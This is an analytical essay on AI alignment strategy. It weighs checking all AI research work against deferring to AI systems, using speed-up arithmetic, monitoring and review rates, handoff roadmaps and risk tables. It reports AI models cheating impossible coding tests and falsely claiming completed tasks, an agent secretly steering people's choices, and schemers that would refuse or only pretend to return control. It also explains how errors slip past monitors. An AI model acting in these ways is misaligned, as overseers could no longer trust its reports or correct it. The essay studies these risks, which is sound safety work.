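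That confirmation is the hardest part in alignment. A theorem that an AI will never pursue hidden goals would need a mathematical definition of a hidden goal and an accurate mathematical description of how a trained network behaves in the world. Without these, proofs can still settle narrower questions, such as whether a piece of security software meets its specification.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. Researchers may train a small model to scheme, find a method that stops it, and then have to judge whether the method would work on a larger model that started scheming by itself. They could understand every step of an argument that it would work and still reach the wrong conclusion. They can't safely test this by putting the larger model where it could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central difficulty because developers can measure only stand-ins for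 alignment, such as performance on honesty tests, and someone has to judge what the results imply.

| Task | How people can check it | How much a checked assistant can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Run them again | Nearly all |
| Formal proofs | A proof-checking program verifies the steps, and a person reads the theorem | The proof, but not the choice of theorem |
| Looking for failures in a model | Reproduce the failure | Any failure it finds, but it can't show that none remain |
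| Judging what a test implies for a stronger AI | Expert argument, with no sure answer | Drafts and objections |
| Combining all the evidence into a verdict on the next AI | No reliable method | Drafts and objections |

A checked assistant could therefore finish most of the engineering and be very good at showing that a safety method fails. But people would still have to decide whether a method works well enough to rely on it for a more capable AI. That judgment may be a small part of the effort if alignment turns out to be mostly an engineering problem, but if alignment needs new concepts, much of the work would go only as fast as people can do it.

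### How much faster the research would go

Suppose AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work twentyfold and the other 20 per cent stays at human speed. A project that used to take 100 weeks would need 4 weeks for the part that AI speeds up and 20 weeks for the rest. It would finish in 24 weeks, about 4.2 times as fast. In general,

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

where S is the total speed-up, h is the share of the work that stays at human speed, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl devised for computers that split a task among several processors. With h at 20 per cent, the total can never exceed 5, however fast the AI is.

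The 20 per cent in the example includes checking. If checking comes on top, the speed-up is smaller. If a person needs one hour to check work that would have taken ten hours to do, checking adds 8 weeks and the speed-up falls to 3.1. If they need three hours, it falls to 2.1.

A 4.2-fold speed-up would still be very valuable. With it, a field of 600 people that doubles every three years would finish 30,000 research-years of work in just under six years instead of about 11. Steps that have to be done in order may speed up less. If half of a 15-year sequence were judgment that stayed at human speed, and AI did the rest twenty times as fast, the sequence would still take almost eight years.

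According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI development as a whole had sped up. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October, mainly by helping researchers rather than working alone.

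Well-specified tasks are easy to check, but alignment research has fewer of them than capabilities research, so the same AIs would probably speed it up less. Both kinds of research also need computing power for experiments, which limits the gains from faster work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that people would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic thought it would take a far larger gain, about ten times the one it had observed.

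A checked assistant could therefore help capabilities research more than safety research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, so they get quick and fairly reliable feedback. How computing is divided also matters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing behind AI-led research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. Even so, if capabilities research speeds up more than safety research, checking everything won't help much without some limit on capability.

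### Errors that survive checking

AIs already do substantial parts of AI research. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and, according to the company, a person's only meaningful role was setting the direction. Bowkis and colleagues cite work in which agents tried to improve a score devised by human researchers, called performance gap recovered. To compute it, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure how much this closes the performance gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Anyone can recompute the score, but it is much harder to judge how well the exercise represents people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs to eventually devise such scores themselves, and a flaw in one would then affect all the research that used it.

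The same AIs sometimes misreport their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks designed to be impossible, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where people can't.

They argue that even AIs that aren't scheming could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. Training rewards an AI for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss. AIs also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. As AIs produce more research, reviewers have less time for each piece. Eventually, people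 may not be able to follow some of the arguments at all.

Errors can also enter when people combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose people put the chance of scheming at 20 per cent before reading the papers. Each paper reports a result that an honest AI would always produce and a schemer would produce half the time. If the ten results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a schemer would pass all ten tests. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher, and another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

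Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to have more of these problems, but they haven't measured whether it does. Their strongest point is that alignment researchers, unlike other scientists, can't rely on correcting their mistakes later. Physicists corrected their mistake about the aether by doing more experiments, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may not get another chance. A cap on capability would weaken this objection, because researchers could make and find many mistakes while their AIs were still under control. The objection would apply in full once they decided to build a more capable AI.

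One possible remedy is to split a hard judgment into parts small enough for people to assess. In a technique called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides until the dispute narrows to one point a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, but some of the parts will still need difficult judgments, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. A person who judged every part would still be trusting the procedure that combined those judgments.

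Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having AIs distil a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people would have time to examine. This seems well suited to developers who never want to defer, although they would have to check that the AIs hadn't left out anything important.

### The comparison with hiring

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disputes the common claim that every AI company plans to have AIs do its "alignment homework". He compares using AI for alignment research to hiring, and nobody would describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work. He wants to hire people more competent than he is, because there is a lot of work to do. Some hires may be disruptive, and others may do work that looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks these risks are more severe with AI but don't change his approach.

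Kokotajlo replied by asking what would happen if the new employee came as ten thousand copies, each thinking fifty times as fast as everyone else. If the organisation put some of them in charge of recruitment, one bad hire could choose the next hires, and the organisation could end up with different aims and lose its founders. Shah answered that Google's chief executive is already in a fairly similar position. Human employees also prepare for interviews, flatter their managers and mislead them about their work. Companies have imperfect solutions to these problems, and Shah expects better ones for AI, because developers can do much more to align or control an AI than an employer can with a person. But he agreed that the evidence so far is of little use for judging whether AIs will scheme, since they aren't yet very capable.

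The comparison with employees is a good argument for using AI labour, but employers don't check everything their employees do. A chief executive without legal training can't check a lawyer's reasoning, so they rely on the lawyer's record, professional rules and the threat of dismissal. Relying on an AI in this way would be deferring to it. A developer that intends to check everything would have to stop assigning AI any work whose results its staff couldn't judge, which few managers do with their employees.

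### Max-C and the capped period in Plan A

A developer that uses AI as a checked assistant also has to decide how capable to let the assistant become. Greenblatt and his co-author describe two capability levels in their roadmap. Minimum handoff capability (Min-H) is the lowest general capability at which an AI, if it were aligned, could take over safety research and strategy. Max-C is the highest capability that control can handle. Max-C depends partly on budgets and methods, so a developer that can afford more monitoring can control a more capable AI.

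If Max-C is above Min-H, the assistant can be capable enough to produce an expert draft of any research people ask for. If Max-C is below Min-H, people will have to do some research themselves because no controllable AI can do it well. In both cases, a developer who never defers has to stop at Max-C, and may gain little from going that far, since the roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the limit sooner.

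Control also doesn't make research correct. Greenblatt and his co-author rank sabotage of safety research second among the threats to guard against before a handoff, after AIs secretly tampering with future models. Containment can keep a scheming AI from escaping, but people still have to check whether the AI's argument about its successor is honest.

The most ambitious use of AIs under containment is the research period in Plan A, when the United States and China keep their AIs at about the level of top human experts. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, says this period lasts about ten years, but the scenario's own dates put it at about five, from the mid-2030s to a handover around 2040.

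The period begins much as a checked-assistant plan would. Researchers get what useful work they can from AIs they don't fully trust, and use it to produce AIs that will do good alignment research without faking it. After that, Alexander writes, the two countries can invest tens of billions of researcher-years in the problem. People couldn't check that much work. Even if the total were only ten billion, 70,000 people reviewing full-time for five years would each have to cover more than 28,000 AI researcher-years a year. So Plan A keeps to the rule only early in the period, and people come to rely on the AIs' research years before they formally hand over any power.

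In Alexander's best case, the AIs would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove things about. People could then check the proof, even if much of the research behind it had gone unchecked, but they would still have to judge whether the theorem captured what they meant by alignment.

### How checking turns into deferring

A developer can also end up relying on unchecked work without planning to. In the worked example, people account for 20 of the 24 weeks. If the AI became twice as fast again, the project would still take 22 weeks. If people's share of the work fell from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, it would take 14.5 weeks, and if AI did everything, 5. A manager in a hurry therefore saves much more time by cutting human involvement than by using a faster AI.

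AI companies already face this pressure. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's statement that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, divide the delegation of AI research into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the most delegated. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent labour for each human workday. Other AIs do much of the review, monitoring the agents and passing a small number of cases to people. Decision-making is the least delegated, and people still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model.

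A company can come to defer to AI without ever deciding to. When agents produce more than the staff can read, the company has another AI sort and summarise the work. The summaries are usually accurate, so reviewers stop opening the originals. The agents' suggestions for the next experiment are usually good too, so managers start approving them routinely. Each step saves time and looks easy to reverse. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a similar change in safety assessments. At first, people assemble the assessment from evidence that AIs helped to gather. Later, the AIs assemble it, and people judge the result much as a funding body judges the output of a research grant.

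Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In a risk assessment, it expects AIs about as capable as its research scientists to routinely do significant technical work "with very little human oversight". According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

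### How much people review now

According to the Apollo report, people review less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity inside the companies, a figure calculated from data that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that about 50 of these reach a person, as Mint also reports. According to Business Today, the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review between 0.00005 and 0.0001 per cent. A footnote in the Apollo report gives the same range. The headline figure is therefore at least a hundred times too high for Anthropic. It matches the top of the range for OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 post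 that OpenAI escalated 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of its coding agents' sessions.

Anthropic also says about 30,000 agents are at work on its most-used internal platform at any one time. If they work around the clock, a transcript covers three to six minutes of one agent's time on average. The 50 transcripts that reach people would then cover two and a half to five hours of work, out of about five million agent-hours a week.

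The arithmetic is sound, but the headline is too broad. According to the body of the report, the figure covers only dedicated safety review, which leaves out engineers who read an agent's code before using it and researchers who examine the results of an experiment. Anthropic's figures also cover only one platform. A low percentage needn't mean poor checking, because people can accept a machine-checked proof without reading the work behind it. A company could also raise the percentage without catching more errors, by running fewer agents.

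It would be more useful to know how many serious errors get past the whole system. Anthropic runs every agent action on that platform through an automated monitor first. In August 2026 the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of that step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

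Pistillo and colleagues also overstate the evidence about decisions. They note that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and write that this means companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads when it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The figure shows that AIs have more freedom in carrying out research, but not that they decide which models to release.

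### Signs that checking has become nominal

Counting approvals can't show whether people still check, because a reviewer who reads carefully and one who approves everything can produce the same record. These signs would be more informative.

- Reviewers almost never reject anything. This could mean that the AI's work is excellent, but nobody can be sure without a test of the reviewers.

- Planted errors get through. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding deliberate flaws to agents' work and counting how many escape both the monitors and the people. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers who suspect a test look harder, so the true rate of missed errors is probably higher.

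- Reviewers see only what AIs have selected and summarised. Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week reach people after automated filtering and AI summaries, so an error in those steps can hide a problem from everyone.

- Reviews come too late to matter. In one incident OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers still handled 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them, though a company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

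- People usually choose what the AI recommends. In a trial that Anthropic published, participants picked the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have picked it anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much the agent influenced them.

- Staff can't explain the work they approved without asking the AI. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

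- The company can't list the decisions that only people may make, or it discovers afterwards that an AI made one of them.

A developer that finds these signs can hire more reviewers, give them better tools or have its AIs produce less. New reviewers need time to learn the work, and a tool that uses AI to review needs checking too. The quickest fix is to slow the AIs to a pace people can follow, but a company competing closely with others will be reluctant to do that.

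## Deferring later instead of now

A developer that finds checking everything too slow can still put off deferring until it has more reason to trust its AIs. Much of what people call not deferring is this kind of postponement. Plan S, the AI Futures Project's name for a complete halt, can work this way too. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the project's view that the best versions of Plan S accept that the agreement to halt will end. In these versions, the world stops making frontier AIs more capable, spends several years planning, and then resumes. It then has to decide again whether to defer.

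Developers can postpone deferring to AI in two ways. They can stop making their AIs more capable and use the time to test them, align them and improve their judgment. Or they can keep making the AIs more capable while putting off the decision about whether to trust them. In both cases, they haven't yet deferred. In Redwood Research's essay on deferring, Greenblatt and Stastny say that slowing down to prepare a better handoff would be great, but that scaling while procrastinating about handoff would be bad.

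### Why waiting is worse if capabilities rise

Greenblatt and Stastny expect more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme, and especially to scheme undetected, partly because they can do more reasoning that nobody can read. A smarter AI is also harder to oversee on any given task, and therefore harder to train to do good work where people can't check the results. It is also harder to contain, and does more damage if somebody steals it or uses it to seize power. Greenblatt and Stastny would therefore defer first to AIs no smarter than top human experts, which might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. Those AIs would then help decide whether to build smarter ones.

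Nobody has shown that scheming rises with capability in this way, and larger models might even scheme less. If much scheming comes from mislabelled data and badly designed training tasks, a larger model that learns from fewer examples could avoid some of it by training on a small set that people had carefully prepared and graded. Waiting while capabilities rose would then be less dangerous than Greenblatt and Stastny think, though the more capable AI would still be harder to contain.

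Greenblatt and Stastny mostly dismiss speed as a reason to wait for a stronger AI, because people need months to make the handoff safe and the AIs' speed afterwards hardly affects the total time. Suppose the preparation takes four months and the AIs then have work that would take ten months at human speed. AIs working 20 times faster would need about two weeks, and AIs working 500 times faster would need less than a day. The faster AI would save about two weeks out of four and a half months, but the developer would have to build something more dangerous to save that time. Greenblatt and Stastny allow an exception if the first AIs are so poor at improving their own alignment that a smarter one would do it much faster, but they think this unlikely.

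They still expect companies to favour scaling, because handing off to AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful AI. A company might deny that it defers at all while deferring wherever that is profitable. It would then take on most of the risk without getting the AIs' help on the hard safety problems. Commercial pressure would lead companies to do some of the preparation, since customers want AIs that do well on work that is fairly hard to check. But customers can't reward a company for removing scheming that they can't see.

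When a developer should pause capability growth also depends on how much time it has. With only a few months, Greenblatt and Stastny would spend most of the delay at the highest capability they could make reasonably safe. With decades, they would slow everything down or pause immediately, and work on alternatives such as brain emulation. With about ten years, they would slow down throughout, spend part of the time just below the point of deferring, and leave part of it for the AIs to use.

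### Min-H and the five stages of the roadmap

Greenblatt and his co-author turn this into a schedule for a company with a short lead. Their roadmap, which they call a very rough draft and compare to internal research notes, has three stages before the handoff, then the handoff and its aftermath.

1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the labour in AI research and development more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job. Until then, AIs are too weak to be a major danger by themselves and can't transform safety research.

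2. During mitigation, AIs are capable enough for scheming to be a serious worry and useful enough to do a lot of safety work. The company keeps them under control and gets as much work out of them as it can. Greenblatt estimates that safety research would go about three times as fast, on average, while AI's boost to research labour rose from threefold to fifteenfold.

3. The pause normally starts when the AIs reach minimum handoff capability, or Min-H. The company stops raising general capability and uses most of its lead to look for scheming and improve the AIs' judgment on work that is hard to check.

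4. At the handoff, people let the AIs manage the rest of the transition.

5. In the aftermath, the AIs have to keep their successors trustworthy while dealing with rivals. They might share an alignment method cheap enough for everyone to use, or stay ahead of the other projects. They might also get governments to restrain the rivals, or sabotage them.

Min-H is defined only by capability, so an AI could reach it and still be a schemer. It requires enough general ability to automate AI research and technical safety work, after some training in narrow skills that doesn't make the AI more capable overall. The reason to pause at this level seems to be that stronger AIs speed up safety work more, and that researchers learn more from AIs close to the ones they will defer to. This assumes that control works well enough as AIs approach that level. A company with a large lead could stop earlier.

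Min-H may also be hard to recognise. Greenblatt's co-author gave an 80 per cent range of 5 to 100 times for how much faster AI research would be by that point. If AIs stay comparatively bad at conceptual work, they might reach Min-H only after becoming extremely good at everything else. A company could then keep scaling for a long time, believing it hadn't yet reached the stopping point.

The company has to leave some of its lead for the AIs because they need time to align each new generation. Greenblatt and Stastny use three months as an example, although they think about one month would probably be enough after a good start. If a company with a six-month lead spends all six months testing, its AIs take over the work just as the rival catches up, and they have to match the rival's pace without time to check their own successors. If it tests for five months, the AIs have a month of lead,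 which they might use to gain more time by negotiating with other developers or slowing them down. The company has reason to test for longer if it finds evidence of scheming, and for less time if its rival is moving faster. Greenblatt and Stastny say that even with this plan, misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely outcome, because a company with so short a lead can't do enough.

### A model in which waiting raises the risk

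A forum post from 2026 sets out the argument for an early handoff as an optimisation problem. A careful company chooses how long to keep training larger models, how long to test them, and how closely to check their work afterwards. Its total risk is the risk of losing control to scheming AIs plus whatever outside risk the AIs fail to prevent.

In the post's main example, the company has three months before a rival's AI begins rapidly improving itself. Dealing with that safely might take 25 to 125 years' worth of intellectual progress at the normal human rate, so the work has to go 100 to 500 times as fast. The author estimates that checked AI work might go 10 times as fast with good methods, but not 100, because checking the work properly is about as hard as doing it. At 10 times the normal rate, the company would make two and a half years of progress in three months, a tenth of the lowest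 estimate.

AIs that nobody checks could work much faster. The author supposes that they think 50 times as fast as people, that increasing the workforce from 1,000 people to 100,000 AIs makes the work another 10 to 20 times as fast, and that working around the clock triples the speed again. If these gains are independent, they multiply to a speedup of between 1,500 and 3,000 times, while the model needs only 500.

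Whether waiting is dangerous depends on that margin. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the AIs have a 20 per cent chance of being schemers, and that testing cuts this to 12 per cent after one month and 8 per cent after two. Suppose also that the work needed is equally likely to be any amount between 25 and 125 years, and that catastrophe follows if the AIs are schemers or the work isn't finished in time.

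| Months spent testing | Chance of scheming | Total risk if AIs work 500 times as fast | Total risk if AIs work 1,500 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 49% | 12% |
| 2 | 8% | 85% | 8% |

If the AIs work at 500 times human speed, each month of testing takes away 42 years of progress, so the company should defer to them at once. At 1,500 times, they can finish even the largest workload in a month, so the company should test for two months and then defer. The author's speed estimates therefore support a longer wait than a speed of 500 times would, but they still support deferring to the AIs over checking all their work.

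The table also assigns a high risk of catastrophe to missed deadlines. If unfinished work led to catastrophe only one time in five, then at 500 times human speed the risk would be 20 per cent with no testing, about 19 per cent after one month and 23 per cent after two, so a short wait would be about as good as none. The author notes that the model leaves out lucky breaks, such as the rival's project stalling or a government stepping in. These favour waiting, because handing off to schemers in the first month removes the chance of being saved by one in the third.

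Relaxing the three-month deadline makes the largest difference. With a ten-year agreement, checked AIs working 10 times as fast could do 100 years' worth of work, which would cover most of the range. The case for a quick handoff comes from the race, and with ten years available, checking would mostly be the better choice under the same model.

A company that spends too long training or testing may leave its AIs too little time to finish their work. It may then train a larger model, but this takes up more time, and the larger model is more likely to scheme. With even less time left, the company is under pressure to train a still larger one. This result doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

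The author suggests avoiding this by training AIs specifically in conceptual reasoning, so that a weaker model could take over the work. Companies will probably neglect this skill because it is hard to measure and earns less money than coding. But better reasoning might also make an AI more likely to notice that its goals differ from its developers'. One commenter described kinds of misalignment in which scheming rises directly with this ability. The author accepts that some of the improvement would carry over to scheming but expects other factors, such as how well an AI can hide its reasoning, to limit it.

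The author also warns against basing overall strategy on the model, because its conclusions depend on unknown quantities and it assumes the company is willing to slow down.

### Plan A's handover in 2040

Plan A postpones deferring to AI until around 2040. The United States and China then hand over to AI what Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. People keep the policy layer, so the American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions. If one of them attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

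Alexander favors the handover because he thinks the dangers of waiting, such as cheating on the agreement or a nuclear war, mostly come from people. Once AIs can block those actions, there is much less need to hurry. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe. In the scenario, they begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but he says this is only for the sake of the story.

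The AIs would have limited authority, but they would still be extremely dangerous if they were misaligned. In Kokotajlo's terms, this is a small decision handoff, because people would still make most of the decisions, but a nearly complete trust handoff. An AI that can stop a president from launching missiles might also be able to launch them itself, and the president could no longer use those weapons against it. So the evidence for trusting it needs to be as strong as for a full handoff.

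One of the writers of *AI 2040* acknowledged in reply to a reader that AIs might not become philosophically competent enough by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The plan relies on many people making progress over years of access to roughly human-level AIs. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the plan can succeed only if somebody solves alignment, but its writers say little about how to encourage companies to fund safety research. If companies neglected that research, holding AI at a safe capability level would achieve much less.

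### What would be enough to stop waiting

Alexander would hand over power once people were "very certain" that the AIs were fully aligned. He would want stronger evidence before anyone built a superintelligence, because a method that works on human-level AIs may not work on smarter ones.

Greenblatt and Stastny don't set a fixed threshold for deferring, because they think the right moment depends on the alternatives. Their reasonable target is AIs that match top human experts in safety research, judgment and strategy, and that stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work. They think most of the difficulty is achieving this for about a month, since the AIs could then help extend it.

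Most of the evidence would come from behavioural tests. The roadmap suggests giving an AI only what people knew in 2005 and seeing whether its strategic ideas look sensible in hindsight, or checking whether it can rediscover unpublished safety research. Researchers could also deliberately build AIs that scheme and see whether their tests detect the scheming. The company would train on some tests and hold others back, so that good results on the held-out tests wouldn't come just from training on them. But results from an AI that might be scheming prove little, and these deliberately built schemers may differ from real ones. Greenblatt and Stastny say they are very uncertain how to turn the results into a probability that deferring will go well.

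Doubts about deferring don't always justify delay. If people or the AIs would notice the likely failures before those failures did serious harm, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest letting people and AIs work in parallel and then deciding whether to continue. The company could also ask the AIs to argue that deferring is safe, but give the argument less weight because the AIs might be scheming.

The company in the forum post would need much less evidence before deferring. Its AIs do well on tasks that are easy to check, tests have found no obvious misalignment, and the company doesn't spend much longer looking because time is short.

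If people demand more than any available test could show, they have refused to defer, even if they describe it as a delay. In the earlier example of papers that all relied on one theory, further tests could never reduce the chance of scheming below about 2.4 per cent, because the theory might be false. A developer that insisted on 1 per cent would wait forever unless it found evidence that didn't depend on the theory. If people set no standard, somebody can always treat a good result as a reason to run another test.

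If capabilities were paused, that refusal would last until the pause collapsed. If they kept rising, the developer would probably drift into deferring without ever deciding that the AIs were good enough.

To avoid this, a developer could write down, before it starts waiting, what evidence it needs, who will judge it, and when they will decide. It also has to say what it will do if the AIs fail. For example, it might set a limit on the chance of scheming and promise that if its estimate is still above that limit on the chosen date, it will publish its evidence and keep the AIs under control while the rival overtakes it. A date without a limit on risk would be no better than an endless wait, because the developer would defer when the day came.

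### Handing decisions back

Deferring to AIs needn't be permanent. AIs might give decisions back because they conclude that people overestimated the outside danger, or deferred without enough public agreement. They might finish a limited task, such as defeating a rogue AI, and then stop. Or they might find that they can't go further without becoming more capable, and that they couldn't trust their more capable selves or successors. Misaligned AIs might even be honest enough on this one question to admit they are misaligned and step down.

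AIs with limited goals would be the most likely to do this. One proposal is that they should stay near human-level intelligence, avoid a sudden industrial boom, and aim only to end the immediate danger, prevent coups and protect people from manipulation. They might slow technological progress within weeks of taking over. Careful AIs would worry about fast progress as much as people do, and might be better at negotiating a slowdown. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that people could tell the AIs to be very cautious about building more capable successors. Someone who wants a pause might therefore see deferring as a way to get one. But a company's leaders could also order the AIs to go as fast as possible, which would destroy some of the value of deferring.

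People would have a lot to do in the meantime, such as advising the AIs on subjects the AIs hadn't mastered and telling them what humans value. But this work might not keep people able to take over again. The commenter who warned that human competence could decline unnoticed added that AIs would take over the most demanding decisions first, and that those decisions build judgment. If the AIs did well, nothing would reveal that human judgment had declined, and paying people to practise would seem wasteful.

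To keep the skill, people would therefore have to do some of the work from beginning to end. For example, a human team could plan a training run or a response to a crisis without seeing the AIs' plan, and then compare the two. Pilots similarly practise flying by hand. This would take time from some of the most useful people, and it could become impossible once the AIs' work was far beyond anything people could do.

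Whether people can take decisions back also depends on the AIs. Corrigible AIs would return them when asked, so if those AIs were aligned but turned out to have poor judgment, they might do only limited damage. Schemers would refuse or only pretend to return them. Greenblatt and Stastny think people would be more likely to recover from deferring to schemers if the AIs were weak, but they don't consider this a promising hope. Being able to take decisions back therefore lowers the risk from honest mistakes much more than the risk from scheming. It also helps more if people defer to AIs near Min-H, since people would have a better chance of taking over the work of an expert-level AI than that of a far more capable one.

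## The risk of deferring measured against each baseline

The risk that deferring adds depends on the alternative. The alternatives differ in who holds back, how far AI may advance in the meantime, and what happens at the end.

| Baseline | Who refrains | Capability allowed | Length | Main way it fails | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed research | Everyone able to build advanced AI | Present systems, used as ordinary software | About 15 years if the field grows fast, 50 or more if it doesn't | The freeze collapses before the research is finished | People align the next system, or enhanced people take over the work |
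| One developer stops | One company | Its present models | Weeks to a few months | Rivals carry on | A rival decides whether to defer |
| MIRI agreement | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China | No new training above 10^24 FLOP | Possibly decades | A state leaves, or better algorithms make small clusters dangerous | Governments lift the limits and a monitored project proceeds |
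| Plan A | The United States and China | A shared limit that rises to about top human experts | About a decade | The deal collapses, or hidden chips are enough for a secret project | AIs take over part of government around 2040 |
| Checked assistant | One company, or all under an agreement | Up to the most capable AI that control can hold | Until people can't keep up or rivals overtake | Errors survive checking, or checking becomes nominal | People verify a solution, or drift into deferring |
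| Deferring later, capability paused | One company with a lead, or all | About the minimum handoff capability | Most of the available lead | The lead runs out, or the tests miss a schemer | Deferring |
| Deferring later, capability rising | Nobody, except from the handoff itself | No limit | Until the company decides or drifts | Stronger AIs scheme or escape | Deferring to a stronger AI |

Plan A and both kinds of delay end with people deferring to AI, so comparing them with deferring now measures the harm or benefit of deferring earlier. If a company stops alone, a rival may eventually defer to AI instead.

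### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose deferring now carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. This figure and all the other inputs in the example are invented.

The alternative is a verified pause that governments intend to last 20 years. The outside risk is 0.1 per cent a year, so the chance of avoiding an outside catastrophe for 20 years is 0.999^20, or about 98 per cent. The pause has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing. The risk is 50 per cent after a collapse and 5 per cent after an orderly end, so the average risk when the pause ends is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5, or 18.5 per cent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe at both stages is 0.98 × 0.815, or about 80 per cent, so the pause carries a risk of about 20 per cent. Deferring now carries 10 percentage points more.

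If one developer stops instead and its rivals carry a 45 per cent risk, deferring lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. The AIs and the 30 per cent risk from deferring are the same in both comparisons.

The result for the pause also reverses if the pause is likely enough to collapse. At a 70 per cent chance of collapse, its total risk rises to about 38 per cent, and deferring lowers the risk by 8 points. The two options are equally risky when the chance of collapse is about 52 per cent. The crude count of nuclear treaties happens to give the same figure for a 20-year deal, at a collapse rate of 3.6 per cent a year. Someone who accepted the example's other numbers and had only the nuclear record as evidence would have no reason to prefer either option.

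| Baseline | Invented inputs | Risk under the baseline | Added risk of deferring now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pause, 20 years | 30% chance of collapse; risk of 50% after a collapse, 5% after an orderly end | 20% | +10 points |
| The same pause, less stable | 70% chance of collapse | 38% | −8 points |
| Human-speed research, 15 years | 23% chance of collapse; other inputs as for the pause | 17% | +13 points |
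| Human-speed research, 50 years | 59% chance of collapse; other inputs as for the pause | 35% | −5 points |
| One developer stops | Rivals carry a 45% risk | 45% | −15 points |
| Checked assistant under an agreement, 10 years | 20% chance of collapse; risk of 50% after a collapse, 8% after an orderly end | 17% | +13 points |
| Checked assistant in a race | 80% chance that rivals overtake, then 45% risk; otherwise 15% | 39% | −9 points |
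| Deferring later, capability paused | 5% chance that a rival overtakes first, then 45% risk; otherwise 20% | 21% | +9 points |
| Deferring later, capability rising | 5% chance of catastrophe while waiting, then 38% risk | 41% | −11 points |

The rows for human research use the same yearly chance of collapse as the 20-year pause, about 1.8 per cent, so they differ only in the length of the wait. The two lengths, 15 and 50 years, are guesses. Waiting for the research is much safer than deferring if it takes 15 years, but somewhat riskier if it takes 50.

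For the checked assistant under an agreement, the 20 per cent covers both a failure of control and the end of the agreement. The risk after an orderly end is 8 per cent instead of 5 because some of the AIs' errors may get past the people checking them. In a race, most of the risk comes from rivals that have stopped checking.

The last row assumes that stronger AIs are more dangerous to defer to, as Greenblatt and Stastny expect. Someone who thinks larger models will scheme less would use a figure below 38 per cent. Waiting would be better than deferring now if the later handoff carried a risk below about 26 per cent.

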